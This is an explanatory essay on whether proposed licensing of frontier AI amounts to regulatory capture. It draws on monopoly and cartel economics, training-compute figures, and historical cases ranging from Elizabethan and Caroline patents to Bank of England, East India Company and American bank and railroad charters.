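# Regulatory Capture, State-Granted Monopolies and the Licensing of Frontier AI

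## The basic terms of monopoly, licence and rent

Some leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have asked governments to regulate them, and critics say the companies really want protection from competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the pace of development. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that benefits the industry it covers, because large laboratories can absorb costs that start-ups cannot, VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

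Testing that charge takes some vocabulary, most of it much older than computing.

### Where monopolies come from

A monopoly is a market with one seller. In seventeenth-century England the word had a narrower meaning, an exclusive right to trade granted by the Crown. That meaning survives in the term "legal monopoly", a market position that the law protects by forbidding others to compete. Examples include a patent and, where it still exists, a national post office's sole right to deliver letters.

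A natural monopoly arises without any prohibition on competitors, where one firm can supply the whole market for less than two firms could. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the formal condition, which economists call subadditive costs: C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where C is the cost of producing a quantity and Q is the sum of two smaller quantities, Q1 and Q2. They illustrate it with a factory large enough to make all the ping-pong balls in the world. Once the factory is built, another ball costs very little to make. Nobody builds a second factory, because competition would push the price down to the cost of making another ball and neither owner would recover the cost of construction.

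A firm can also end up alone, or nearly alone, because customers prefer its product or because it produces more cheaply than its rivals. Others remain free to compete, and the firm keeps its position as long as it keeps its lead. Network effects can widen an early lead, since a social network becomes more useful as more people join it. But Goldstein and Salib point to MySpace, which collapsed quickly once Facebook entered the market.

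Many real monopolies are mixtures. An electricity grid may be a natural monopoly that the state also protects by law in return for control over its prices. A patent holder usually got its legal monopoly by being the first to invent something. The patent covers the invention and not the need it serves, so a rival may sell a different drug for the same disease. One way to sort out such cases is to ask what would happen if the law stopped excluding competitors. If entrants (firms trying or able to start in the market) would take customers from the incumbent (the firm already established there), the legal protection mattered. If no firm would enter, the monopoly comes from costs or performance. It is often hard to find out which is true, because firms that a prohibition kept from starting leave no records.

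### What a monopoly is worth

Suppose buyers will take more of a good only at a lower price, following the rule P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold in a year. Each unit costs 20 to make, including an ordinary return on investors' money.

If anyone may enter the trade, the price settles at 20, because at any higher price a newcomer could undercut the existing sellers and still cover its costs. At 20, buyers take 80 units.

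When one firm has the sole right to sell, its revenue is price times quantity, or 100Q − Q². To sell one more unit, it has to lower the price on all the others too, so an extra unit adds only 100 − 2Q to revenue, which is less than the price. The firm expands until that addition equals the 20 that another unit costs, which gives a quantity of 40 and a price of 60.

The firm earns 40 above cost on each of 40 units, or 1,600 a year. Economists call this a rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep a firm or resource in its present use, rather than payment for the use of property. The firm would carry on producing without the 1,600, since the cost of 20 per unit already includes enough return to keep its investors.

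Buyers lose more than the firm gains. Their surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls from 3,200 under competition (half of 80 times 80) to 800 under monopoly (half of 40 times 40). Of the 2,400 they lose, 1,600 goes to the firm as rent. The other 800 is the deadweight loss, which nobody receives. It is the value, above cost, of the 40 units that buyers would have paid more than 20 each for but the monopolist does not make.

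The 1,600 is also the most a buyer would pay the state for a year of the privilege. If several bidders compete in an open auction, the winning bid should come close to that figure, and the treasury gets nearly all the rent. Consumers do not benefit, because the fee is the same however many units the firm sells. The firm's most profitable price is still 60, and the deadweight loss is still 800. Without an auction, firms may spend similar sums on winning over officials, and much of that spending produces nothing.

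The example assumes the product already exists, which makes competition look better than it should. If developing the product cost money, part of the 1,600 repays the developer, and a firm that expected no such surplus might never have started. Goldstein and Salib make this argument about AI. Citing work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize, they argue that some market power can raise innovation enough to outweigh the harm from higher prices. The theory alone cannot determine how much market power is enough.

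### Cartels and limited numbers of licences

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to act as one. Three firms in the example could hold their joint output to 40, charge 60 and earn a profit of about 533 each. Such agreements are fragile because each member can gain by cheating. If two members keep to their quotas and the third secretly doubles its output, the price drops only to about 47 and the third firm's profit rises to about 711. Courts in most countries will not enforce the agreement because competition law forbids it. Cartels hold together better when a government enforces the quotas.

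The state may instead license a fixed number of firms and forbid everyone else to trade, as many cities have done with taxis. In the standard model of such a market, which Augustin Cournot published in 1838, the firms make no agreement with each other. Each picks the output that maximises its own profit given what the others produce. With three licences, each firm makes 20 units, the price is 40 and each earns 400.

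| Market | Price | Quantity | Total rent | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Three licensed firms, no agreement | 40 | 60 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Monopoly, or a cartel that holds | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |

A cap on the number of licences can therefore be worth a good deal to the firms that hold them, even where none has a monopoly. Suppose the state considers issuing a fourth licence. Each of the four firms would earn 256 a year, so the newcomer would pay up to 256 a year for the licence. The three incumbents would each lose 144 a year, so together they would pay up to 432 a year to keep the newcomer out and could outbid it. Sacks's complaint fits this case better than monopoly in the strict sense, since he objects to an advantage for "big labs", in the plural.

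The same arithmetic shows that a market may support only one firm even without a cap. If each firm has a fixed cost of 1,000 a year, a lone seller charging 60 still makes a profit of 600. Two sellers competing in Cournot's way would each earn about 711 before the fixed cost, so both would lose money. It would therefore be a mistake to blame the law if that market had only one firm.

### Licences and their alternatives

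A licence is official permission to do something that is unlawful without it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses licensing as one of several ways to oversee advanced AI, including registration, disclosure, voluntary certification and a supervisory authority with power to punish developers who ignore safety standards. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which such rules would cover.

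Under a registration rule, a company about to release a new AI model must tell an authority who it is and what it is building, but the authority cannot stop the release. Under a disclosure rule, the company must publish or hand over information, such as the results of its safety tests, for others to judge. Under certification, an assessor confirms that the model meets a standard. If certification is voluntary, the company may release the model without it, though cautious customers may go elsewhere. Under a liability rule, the company needs nobody's consent to release the model, but a court can make it pay if the model injures someone. Under a licensing rule, the company commits an offence if it releases the model before the authority agrees.

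Registration, disclosure and liability all cost money, which can keep small firms out. A licence can also shut out a firm that is able and willing to pay.

A statute's name is a poor guide to which of these it creates. If officials can strike a company off a register, and trading while unregistered is an offence, the register is a licensing system. A certificate that is legally required before sale is also a licence. Liability rules can become a licensing system too if they require firms to carry insurance. A company that no insurer will cover then cannot lawfully trade, so the insurers are in effect the licensing authority.

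Amodei's proposal of June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comes close to licensing. Anthropic had until then campaigned for disclosure laws. Amodei now asked for compulsory testing of models above a certain size by a qualified third party, with a government power to "block or deter deployment" of any that posed unacceptable risks. As he describes it, a developer would not need a permit. But since every covered model would have to be tested and the government could then forbid its release, the main remaining difference from a licence is that the developer could release the model if officials did nothing.

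### Discretionary and rule-bound licences

A rule-bound licence is one that officials must issue to every applicant who meets published criteria. A driving licence is rule-bound, because everyone who passes the test gets one, however many drivers there already are. A discretionary licence is one that officials may refuse without having to apply published criteria.

Whether officials have discretion over licences matters more for competition than almost anything else about the licensing system. In the example, a price of 60 would attract newcomers. Under a rule-bound system, they would meet the criteria, get their licences and bring the price down towards 20 plus the cost of qualifying. Officials with discretion can instead stop at three firms, which leaves a rent of 1,200 a year, or at one, which leaves 1,600. Because these officials decide who receives the rent, applicants have a strong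 reason to seek their favour, and so do existing licence holders if licences need renewing.

A serious argument for discretion is that criteria written in advance cover only the dangers someone foresaw, and Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous abilities can appear in AI models unexpectedly. An authority bound to its published criteria would have to approve an unsafe model that met them all. Amodei acknowledges the opposite danger when he asks for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Whether such measures would make the blocking power rule-bound depends on how precisely a law defined an unacceptable risk.

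Published licensing criteria can still give officials wide discretion or keep newcomers out. A criterion such as "adequate safeguards" leaves nearly everything to the judgement of the official who reads it. A requirement of ten years' experience in the trade involves no discretion, but it excludes all newcomers.

### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Anderljung and colleagues added the condition that the model could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, but conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulators to use. They suggested starting with models whose training used more computing power than some very high threshold. Laws have usually used such a threshold since.

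Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out while adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes the two main stages of training: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Running at a realistic fraction of their top speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a month to perform 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

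Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Plenty of large companies could pay that once, but staying at the frontier costs far more, because developers also need chips for experiments before the final run and for serving customers afterwards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates computing capacity at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalent chips, at about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The margins of error are wide enough that DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times what it spent the year before.

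No statute reserves frontier AI to these five companies. Their position rests on cost and performance, and people disagree about how secure it is. Goldstein and Salib think it is insecure because followers can catch up for much less money. Each further step in ability takes many times more computing power than the last, but better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level, so a company content to be six months behind can spend a small fraction of what the leader spent. They give DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, as an example. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives some reason to expect more concentration at the top. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic were adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole. If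 the two began with a fifth of the total and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 80% within five years. Both views can be right, because a company may be able to match an earlier frontier model without being able to build the next one.

Compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to a model's capability. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. But Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, observed that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

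## How rulers sold monopolies for revenue

A ruler who can forbid competition can sell the exclusive right to a trade. English monarchs sold or gave away such rights in many trades between the 1560s and 1640. Chartered trading companies and banks grew out of similar bargains, but the domestic trades are the simplest examples.

### The bargain

An English monarch who needed money around 1600 had few good ways of raising it. New taxes required a vote of Parliament, and members used the occasion to air grievances. The Crown also had few officials of its own and depended on local magistrates, who, as Price found in *The English Patents of Monopoly* (1906), usually cared more about their neighbours' good will than about orders from London.

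A monopoly avoided both difficulties. Someone, often a courtier, asked for the sole right to make or sell a good, and the monarch granted it by letters patent, an open letter under the royal seal. The modern word "patent" comes from these letters, though many of them had nothing to do with inventions. In return, the grantee might lend the Crown money, or pay a lump sum, a yearly fee or a charge on each unit sold. The Crown forbade everyone else to trade in the good and often let the grantee search workshops and seize goods. The grantee then raised the price, so buyers paid for the arrangement.

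Elizabeth I used the starch monopoly of the 1590s to collect a debt. Young, one of the courtiers with an interest in the monopoly, owed her £9,000 that he could not repay. His share brought in £500 a year, and the queen took all of it towards the debt, so people who bought starch were in effect paying off what Young owed her.

A monopoly can cost buyers as much as a tax. In the earlier example, the good costs 20 to make and demand is P = 100 − Q. A tax of 40 a unit on freely competing sellers would raise the price to 60, cut sales to 40 units and bring in 1,600. A monopoly would produce the same price, sales and surplus. But a ruler needs Parliament's consent to levy the tax, and officials to count what every seller makes. A monopolist polices the trade at its own expense, may pay the ruler in advance, and takes much of the blame.

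A tax and a monopoly differ more as time passes. If a newcomer finds a way to make the good for 10, a monopoly makes it illegal for them to enter the trade. Under a tax they can enter, and the price falls to 50 once others copy the method.

Grantees ran a risk too, because a ruler who can grant a monopoly can also cancel it or grant another. In 1617 the Privy Council, the monarch's executive council, resolved to hear no more petitions that might discourage the holders of a patent for steel. Within a few years it had moved to cancel a second steel patent and was backing a third. Price thought this insecurity reduced the value of patents.

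### Elizabeth's patents and the playing-card case

The policy began as a way to bring foreign skills to England. Giacopo Acontio, an Italian engineer, told Elizabeth in 1559 that others would copy his furnaces and wheel-driven machines without paying him unless she protected him. Between 1561 and 1570 she granted twelve patents for chemical products and processes, such as soap and alum, and six for machines. An "inventor" could simply be the first person to bring a technique into the country.

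By the 1580s Elizabeth was also granting patents for salt, starch and paper to men who did not claim to have introduced them. These grants took trades away from the people already working in them. Most holders paid only nominal fees, and Price doubted that the fees covered the cost of defending the patents. Elizabeth gained mainly by saving on salaries. Thomas Wilkes, for example, received his salt patent as a reward for his service, and it provided a principal part of his living. In *'Bloodsuckers of the Commonwealth'*, a study of petitions against the monopolies, Paterson calls them a central tool of Crown finance. That is true of Elizabeth's reign only if Crown finance includes rewards to courtiers as well as cash.

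Parliament protested in 1597, and Elizabeth promised reforms that she did not make. In November 1601 Laurence Hide introduced a bill to define which patents were lawful. When her ministers failed to quiet the House of Commons, Elizabeth offered to act herself. She cancelled the most hated patents by proclamation and left the rest to the courts. The Commons were delighted, although she kept the power to grant new patents.

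A test case followed within months. Edward Darcy, who held the sole right to import, make and sell playing cards, sued a London haberdasher, Thomas Allein, for infringing it. The Crown's lawyers, led by Edward Coke, argued in *Darcy v Allein* that card-playing was a vanity that wasted servants' time, so the queen could suppress it or allow as much of it as she chose. Nicholas Fuller replied for Allein that the patent did not restrain card-playing. Darcy himself had pleaded that he had imported 4,000 gross of cards "for the necessary use of the subject".

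The court decided for Allein in 1603, just after the queen's death. It held that any trade that kept people from idleness was useful to the country, and that a monopoly would raise the price, lower the quality and impoverish the people who had worked in the trade before. It also held that the grant was contrary to the common law and that the queen must have been deceived when she made it. The judges' point about price is now standard economics, but their point about quality is less certain, since a monopolist may find it profitable to make a good product.

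Fuller had conceded one exception. A person who brought a new trade or machine into the kingdom by his own expense or wit could have a monopoly for a reasonable time, until others learned how to do it. Price regarded this as the first clear statement of the principle behind modern patents.

The decision did little to stop the grants. James I condemned monopolies when he took the throne and again in 1610, but his officials relaxed their scrutiny of grants after 1616, when he was short of money and Parliament had refused him taxes. In 1620 one letter-writer reported that people had complained of eight or nine monopolies at the start of the reign, and that there were now scores. A court could strike down a patent only if someone brought a case, and the Privy Council sometimes forbade such suits.

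### The Statute of Monopolies and its exceptions

In 1621 Parliament punished two agents of the most notorious patents and impeached Francis Bacon, the lord chancellor. The formal charge was bribery, but Price attributes much of the hostility toward Bacon to his approval of the patents. Three years later Parliament passed the Statute of Monopolies, which declared illegal any grant of the sole right to buy, make, work or use a commodity. The statute left common-law courts to decide whether such grants were valid and set heavy penalties for anyone who obtained an order to obstruct a court's judgment. Nachbar, in *Monopoly, Mercantilism, and Intellectual Property* (2005), concludes from this period that political coalitions are a more promising way to restrain modern intellectual property law than litigation.

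The *Statute of Monopolies 1623* had large exceptions. Section VI allowed patents of up to fourteen years for new inventions, and some older patents could run for up to twenty-one. Section IX protected the privileges of towns, merchant companies and any company or fellowship of a trade.

Parliament meant the last of these to protect the craft guilds, associations of small masters who controlled entry to a trade in their own town. Price thought members' sympathy for the small masters kept them from seeing that guild privileges were monopolies too. Members also had warning of how others might use the exception. Bacon had pointed out in 1601 that Hide's bill was inconsistent in sparing corporations, and Paterson describes how promoters under James set up new companies to disguise monopolies. The Starchmakers' Company, which James chartered in 1607, gave a few London makers control of the country's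 starch, and the London grocers complained that prices had doubled.

### The soap company

Charles I ruled without Parliament from 1629 to 1640 and needed income that did not require its approval. In January 1632 he chartered the Company of Soapmakers of Westminster to exploit a recent patent for making soap from English materials. The company agreed to make 5,000 tons a year and pay him £4 a ton. That came to £20,000 a year, more than 3% of the Crown's annual revenue according to Yamamoto's *Washerwomen, Invisible Agency and the Making of a Constitutional Crisis* (2025).

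On paper the company had only the right to test other makers' soap, not a monopoly over ordinary soap. Charles gradually turned this right into control of the trade. In June 1632 he banned imports of soap and of potash, the alkali used in making it, and ordered domestic makers to use only vegetable oil, although London's soap-boilers normally used whale oil. The company did the inspecting, so it could approve its own soap and reject its competitors' under a rule that looked like a quality standard anyone could meet.

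Star Chamber, a court of royal councillors and judges, imprisoned sixteen soap-boilers who kept making soap and imposed fines of £500 to £1,500. Two died in custody. The company rejected applications from other makers, who had served the full seven years' apprenticeship. In 1634 Charles allowed the company to use the fish oil that he still denied to its rivals. The next year he forbade shops to sell any soap but the company's.

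The Westminster company still struggled. Its soap was more alkaline than the old kind and hurt washerwomen's hands, and Yamamoto argues that the women's refusal to use it helped bring the company down. To regain their trade, the excluded soap-boilers formed a London company in 1637, agreed to pay the Westminster company £43,000 for its rights and £20,050 for its plant and materials, and offered Charles twice what he had first accepted.

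| Terms agreed | Payment to the Crown per ton | Crown's income on 5,000 tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Westminster company, 1632 | £4 | £20,000 |
| Westminster company, 1636 | £6 | £30,000 |
| London company, 1637 | £8 | £40,000 |

Soap prices give a rough idea of how much the monopoly cost buyers. According to a pamphlet of 1641 that Price cites, ordinary soft soap had cost 50 to 54 shillings a barrel before the monopoly and cost about 75 under the terms of 1636. The better "crown" soap had gone from about 65 shillings to 96. A barrel held 256 pounds, so the increase was between £9 and £14 a ton. On 5,000 tons, buyers would have paid an extra £45,000 to £70,000 a year, while the Crown was due £30,000. The true figure was probably lower, because the company sold less than it had hoped. The pamphlet also appeared when the monopoly was in disgrace, and its writer had reason to understate the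 old prices.

Charging by the ton did more harm than charging a fixed yearly fee because it raised the cost of producing each additional unit. In the numerical example, a charge of 20 a unit would lead the monopolist to cut output from 40 to 30 and raise the price from 60 to 70. The treasury would receive 600 and the firm would keep 900, while the deadweight loss would grow from 800 to 1,250.

### How much reached the treasury

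The Westminster company appears to have paid Charles little or nothing until it was wound up. Price calculated that its members were then due nearly £30,000 of the £43,000, after deducting £8,000 for the king and £6,000 for lawsuits. A few thousand pounds of that went on bribes to the lord treasurer, the Earl of Portland, who had been the company's patron. Price was not certain that the London soap-boilers ever paid the full sum.

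The London company was a much better source of income. By about 1640 it brought in £29,125 a year, which at £8 a ton implies sales of about 3,600 tons. Wine licences brought Charles £30,000 and tobacco licences £13,050. Price estimated that Charles's father, James, received hardly £50 in true monopoly payments in 1619, when the royal alum works were losing him thousands.

John Pym, who led the attack on monopolies in Parliament in 1640, said that the wine patent took £230,000 a year from the public. If so, the king received 13% of it. The Earl of Clarendon, a moderate royalist, wrote that such projects raised £200,000 a year, of which scarcely £1,500 reached the king. Neither estimate is reliable, because Pym had a political reason to choose a large figure for the public's loss and Price thought Clarendon's £1,500 was too low. But Pym and Clarendon both believed that most of the money never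 reached the king.

Charles's government sold privileges to the highest bidder, but much of the money went to the courtiers who arranged the sales. Enforcement and lawsuits used up more of it.

The Long Parliament, which met in November 1640, cancelled many of the monopolies, including those for salt and wine, but the London soap company survived. Parliament began taxing soap in 1643, and Price suggests that a few large, visible workshops were easier to tax than many small ones. When independent makers challenged the company under the Statute of Monopolies, the Court of Exchequer upheld its charter in 1656, seven years after Charles's execution. The judge reasoned that the law had always allowed grants that put a trade in good order, even at some people's expense, and condemned only those that concentrated it in a few hands. The independent makers could fairly have replied that the company's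 charter also concentrated the soap trade in a few hands.

### Tax farming in France

A government with few officials can also raise money by farming its taxes. A tax farmer pays the state an agreed sum for the right to collect a tax and keeps whatever he collects above that. The state still sets the rate, and anyone may sell the taxed good. If the tax in the example is 20 a unit and raises 1,200, a farmer who expects to spend 200 on collection will offer up to 1,000. He can make more by collecting more strictly or at lower cost. Unlike someone who has bought a monopoly, he cannot raise the tax or reduce the number of sellers.

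France ran the largest such system. From 1726 until the Revolution, a company of financiers called the General Farm held leases, usually for six years, to collect customs duties, taxes on drink and other indirect taxes. It also lent the Crown money. Because the Farm paid an agreed sum, royal income was more predictable than under Charles I's charge per ton of soap, which raised less whenever soap sold badly.

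The salt tax, or *gabelle*, combined a farmed tax with a monopoly. In much of France the Crown held the sole right to sell salt, which it leased to the Farm. Households in the most heavily taxed provinces had to buy a minimum amount each year at an official price many times higher than the price in Brittany, which was exempt. Smuggling across the provincial borders became a large and dangerous business. The Farm held its monopoly only until the lease ran out, and the Crown fixed the price. The Westminster soap-makers, by contrast, had a charter with no end date and helped to decide whose soap was lawful.

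### The reasons given for monopolies

Rulers and grantees rarely defended a monopoly as a way of raising money. In *A Proclamation concerning the wellmaking of soap*, Charles said he wanted to promote native materials, prevent fraud by soap-makers and curb excessive prices. He added employment for the poor in the later *A Proclamation concerning the well-ordering the Trade*. To judge each reason, we need to know whether the benefit appeared and whether it required keeping competitors out.

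Quality did not justify the soap monopoly. The first public trial, in 1624, found that the new soap damaged fine linen. A second trial in 1633 went better, and Charles I publicised the result, but he soon had to let the company make the old soap for dyers and others who would not use the new kind. Inspection could also fail to ensure quality in the cloth trade, where James I gave the Duke of Lennox the right to examine and seal new types of fabric. Critics complained that the duke's agents rented out the seals, so that drapers could stamp their own cloth.

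People who defended a monopoly as a source of employment usually counted the jobs in the favoured firm and left out those its rivals would lose. Sir George Bruce petitioned for a salt patent in about 1611, according to a summary on British History Online. He promised better salt at 16 pence a bushel, when earlier patentees could charge 20, and said he employed at least 1,000 people. They were already making salt, which he sold to the earlier patentees, so the new grant was not needed to create their jobs. The soap monopoly put established master soap-makers and their workmen out of business.

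Starting new industries was the best reason for granting monopolies, and some patents did help to do this. The Yorkshire alum works began under royal protection and cost James a great deal, but they were earning the Crown a modest income by 1640 and lasted into the nineteenth century. Price also found little to object to in the patents for machines, which took away nobody's existing trade. But most of the successful machines of the period had no patent.

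A new trade could also arrive without a monopoly, as glass-making did. Two merchants received a patent in 1567 to introduce the glass-making methods of Lorraine, but they quarrelled with their skilled workmen and achieved little. French families without exclusive rights built up the industry instead. Later patentees used the Privy Council to suppress the works of some of these families, and hired others to run works of their own.

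Price mainly criticized the Crown for often protecting a new producer from both imports and English rivals. A ban on imports alone would have left English firms to compete with each other, but a firm sheltered from both had little reason to improve. A company at Shields, in north-east England, received such protection for salt in the 1630s. In its first year, the eastern fishing towns ran short of salt, which cost more there than it did west of Southampton. After the Long Parliament cancelled the monopoly, the Shields works could compete with Scottish salt only when duties protected them, and they collapsed when Oliver Cromwell's union with Scotland removed the duties.

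## Chartered companies, bank charters and the move to general laws

Charles I sold monopolies for a yearly income. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament took control of public finance, and England began a series of expensive wars with France. The government needed large sums at once, so it granted privileges in return for loans. The Statute of Monopolies did not prevent this, because it restricted the Crown but left Parliament free to create monopolies.

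### The Bank of England

In 1694 Parliament offered a charter to a group of investors who would lend the government £1.2 million. The government promised them £100,000 a year (8% interest plus a £4,000 management fee) and set aside particular taxes to pay it. *Paying for privilege* (Broz and Grossman, 2004) explains that these terms suited both sides because the government never had to repay the principal, while investors who wanted their money back could sell their shares in the new Bank of England.

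The charter allowed the Bank to issue notes but did not protect it from rivals. A year later Parliament chartered a competitor, the Land Bank, which never opened because its promoters could not raise the loan they had promised. The Bank of England then bargained for protection. In 1697 Parliament agreed to charter no other bank, and in 1708 it barred groups of more than six people from banking in England, though smaller partnerships could still compete.

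The government could repay the loan and dissolve the Bank at any time after August 1705, on a year's notice, but the Bank could not demand early repayment. Each new charter postponed that date, and the government usually got something in return.

| Charter | What the government received | What the Bank received | Earliest closing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1694 | £1.2 million at 8% | The right to operate as a corporation | 1705 |
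| 1697 | £1 million in new subscriptions, mostly paid in government IOUs then selling at a 40% discount | No other bank by act of Parliament | 1710 |
| 1708 | £400,000 without interest | Ban on larger banking partnerships | 1732 |
| 1742 | £1.6 million without interest | Monopoly confirmed | 1764 |
| 1764 | A fee of £110,000, and £1 million at 3% for two years | Monopoly confirmed | 1786 |
| 1781 | £2 million at 3% for three years | Monopoly confirmed | 1812 |
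| 1800 | £3 million without interest for six years | Monopoly confirmed | 1833 |

Renewal dates let the state charge more when the monopoly proved more valuable than expected, but they helped less when the state urgently needed money. In 1781 the prime minister, Lord North, sought to renew the Bank of England's charter five years early to raise money for the American war. George Savile, a member of Parliament, objected that "the public had an estate to sell" and that North was selling it too cheaply. He valued the monopoly at several million pounds and put the price at £150,000, which is what the government would save by borrowing £2 million for three years at 3% if it would otherwise have to pay 5.5%. Savile wanted to wait for peace, when the government could get a better price, but the Commons approved the deal by 109 votes to 30.

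Nobody could say exactly what the monopoly was worth. The Bank's governor attributed part of its profits to its reputation and large capital, while Savile attributed all of them to the charter. Broz and Grossman found that Parliament was more likely to renew the charter after government deficits had grown and the Bank's share price had risen. This is consistent with the state using renewals to raise money, though nine renewals are few for a statistical test. The share price also tended to rise after a renewal, which suggests that the Bank kept some of the rent, although part of the rise may have been relief that the uncertainty was over.

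The Bank collected a rent, but O'Brien and Palma (2023), in *Not an ordinary bank but a great engine of state*, credit it with lending heavily to private business and helping to make Britain a dominant power. This supports having such a bank more than it supports forbidding others to build large ones. Critics blamed the financial crisis of 1825 on the weakness of country banks, which the law had kept small. Parliament, which by then had other ways to borrow, loosened the monopoly after the crisis.

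### The East India loan

Elizabeth I gave the East India Company the sole right to English trade with Asia in 1600. But her successors repeatedly licensed its competitors, as Bogart shows in *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (2017). James I chartered a Scottish rival in 1617, and the company had to help buy it out. Charles I took a £10,000 stake in another rival.

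In the 1690s the House of Commons resolved that all English subjects could trade with the East Indies unless an act of Parliament prohibited it. The East India Company had only a royal charter, so rivals could challenge its monopoly. The government also needed money. In 1697 it spent £7.9 million and collected £3.3 million in taxes. The company offered to lend it £500,000 at 4%, and a rival syndicate offered £2 million at 8% in return for exclusive rights to the trade. The syndicate's loan would cost £160,000 a year in interest instead of £20,000, but it was four times as large, and its backers had friends in the Whig party, which then controlled the government. Parliament accepted the syndicate's offer and allowed the old company to trade only until September 1701. Broz and Grossman date the new company to 1698, while Bogart dates it to 1697.

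The two companies soon agreed to merge, which restored the monopoly. As they completed the merger, Queen Anne's government demanded another loan of £1.2 million, this time without interest. The government now owed the united company £3.2 million at an average interest rate of 5%. The company had its monopoly for at least eighteen years, after which the government could end it only by giving three years' notice and repaying the whole debt. The debt helped protect the monopoly, since any Parliament that wanted to open the trade would first have to find £3.2 million.

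In 1730 a group of merchants offered to refinance the government's debt at a lower rate of interest and set up a company that would license individual traders for a fee. The Commons rejected the plan by 223 votes to 138. The existing company paid £200,000, accepted a lower rate of interest and kept its monopoly until at least 1769. Competition for the monopoly got the public better terms but did not open the trade to other merchants.

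Parliament opened trade with India in 1813. By then northern manufacturers had gained influence, the company had lost many of its allies in the Commons, and customs revenue from Indian goods had been falling. Revenue from Chinese tea was rising sharply, and Parliament left the China monopoly in place until 1833.

### Bank charters and state budgets in America

The US Constitution took away the states' power to tax imports or issue paper money, but a state legislature could still charter a bank that issued notes. Before the late 1830s, each bank charter generally required a separate act, so the legislature could bargain over each one.

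Sylla, Legler and Wallis (1987), in *Banks and State Public Finance in the New Republic*, used the financial reports of fifteen eastern states to estimate how much revenue the states received from those bargains between the 1790s and 1860. They counted dividends on bank shares, taxes on banks and one-off payments for charters, but not loans. Banks supplied about a fifth of state revenue across all the states and years. In Massachusetts they typically supplied half or more after 1820, and the state collected no general property tax in many of those years. Banks' share of revenue reached 70% in Delaware in the late 1840s, but stayed below 20% in New York, Vermont and Virginia in every five-year period.

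The totals leave out some of what banks paid. Connecticut, for example, required some new banks to give money to Yale or to an asylum, and that money never passed through the treasury.

Maryland sold protection from competition openly. When the charters of its existing banks were due to expire in 1815, it offered to extend them to 1835 if the banks paid a tax for schools and invested in a turnpike road. In return, it promised to charter no new banks in Baltimore during that time. It later extended the promise to 1845, when the banks agreed to finance another road.

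A state that relies on an industry for revenue may gain or lose by keeping competitors out, depending on how it collects that revenue. In the earlier example, where a monopolist earns a rent of 1,600 a year, a state that owns half the firm receives 800. It would lose all of this if open competition brought the price down to cost, so it wants a monopoly. Suppose instead that the state owns no shares and charges a tax of 10 a unit. A monopolist would sell 35 units and pay 350 in tax, while competing firms would sell 70 units and pay 700, so the state wants as many sales as possible.

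Wallis, Sylla and Legler developed a similar idea, which they called "fiscal interest", to explain why some states limited the number of banks. Pennsylvania owned a great deal of bank stock and deliberately restricted entry. Massachusetts had sold its shares after the War of 1812 and taxed bank capital at 1% a year, so each new bank added to its revenue.

### New Jersey's railroad

In 1830 New Jersey chartered the Camden and Amboy Railroad and a canal company, and the two soon combined. The railroad agreed to pay the state a duty on passengers and goods crossing New Jersey. Over the next two years the state also received 2,000 shares, and the companies received a guaranteed monopoly of rail traffic between New York and Philadelphia, according to Rutgers University Libraries' *Commonly Called the Joint Companies*.

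The contract penalised New Jersey if it let in a competitor. Woodward (2021) describes terms under which the duties and dividends would stop once a rival line between the two cities was running. The rival would have to pay at least as much in tax, so the state could replace the lost duties, but it stood to lose the dividends.

New Jersey's government was small, and around 1844 it took in about $170,000, of which about $72,000, or 42%, came from the two companies. In an article in Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, a researcher named Jerneck put the share at almost all of the state's revenue for many years. The share may have been that high in other years, but it was not around 1844.

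Robert Stockton, the canal company's president, defended the arrangement in letters of 1864, published as *Defence of the System of Internal Improvements*. He compared the companies to a farmer who rents land and pays the owner a share of the crop, although a tenant farmer cannot stop the neighbours from growing the same crop. He also argued that nobody would have risked building the canal or the railroad without protection, since investors had taken only 1,300 of the canal's 15,000 shares when they first went on sale. This is a reasonable argument for protecting the canal for a time, but a weaker one for protecting the railroad, because Stockton himself recalled that local investors had readily bought most of its stock.

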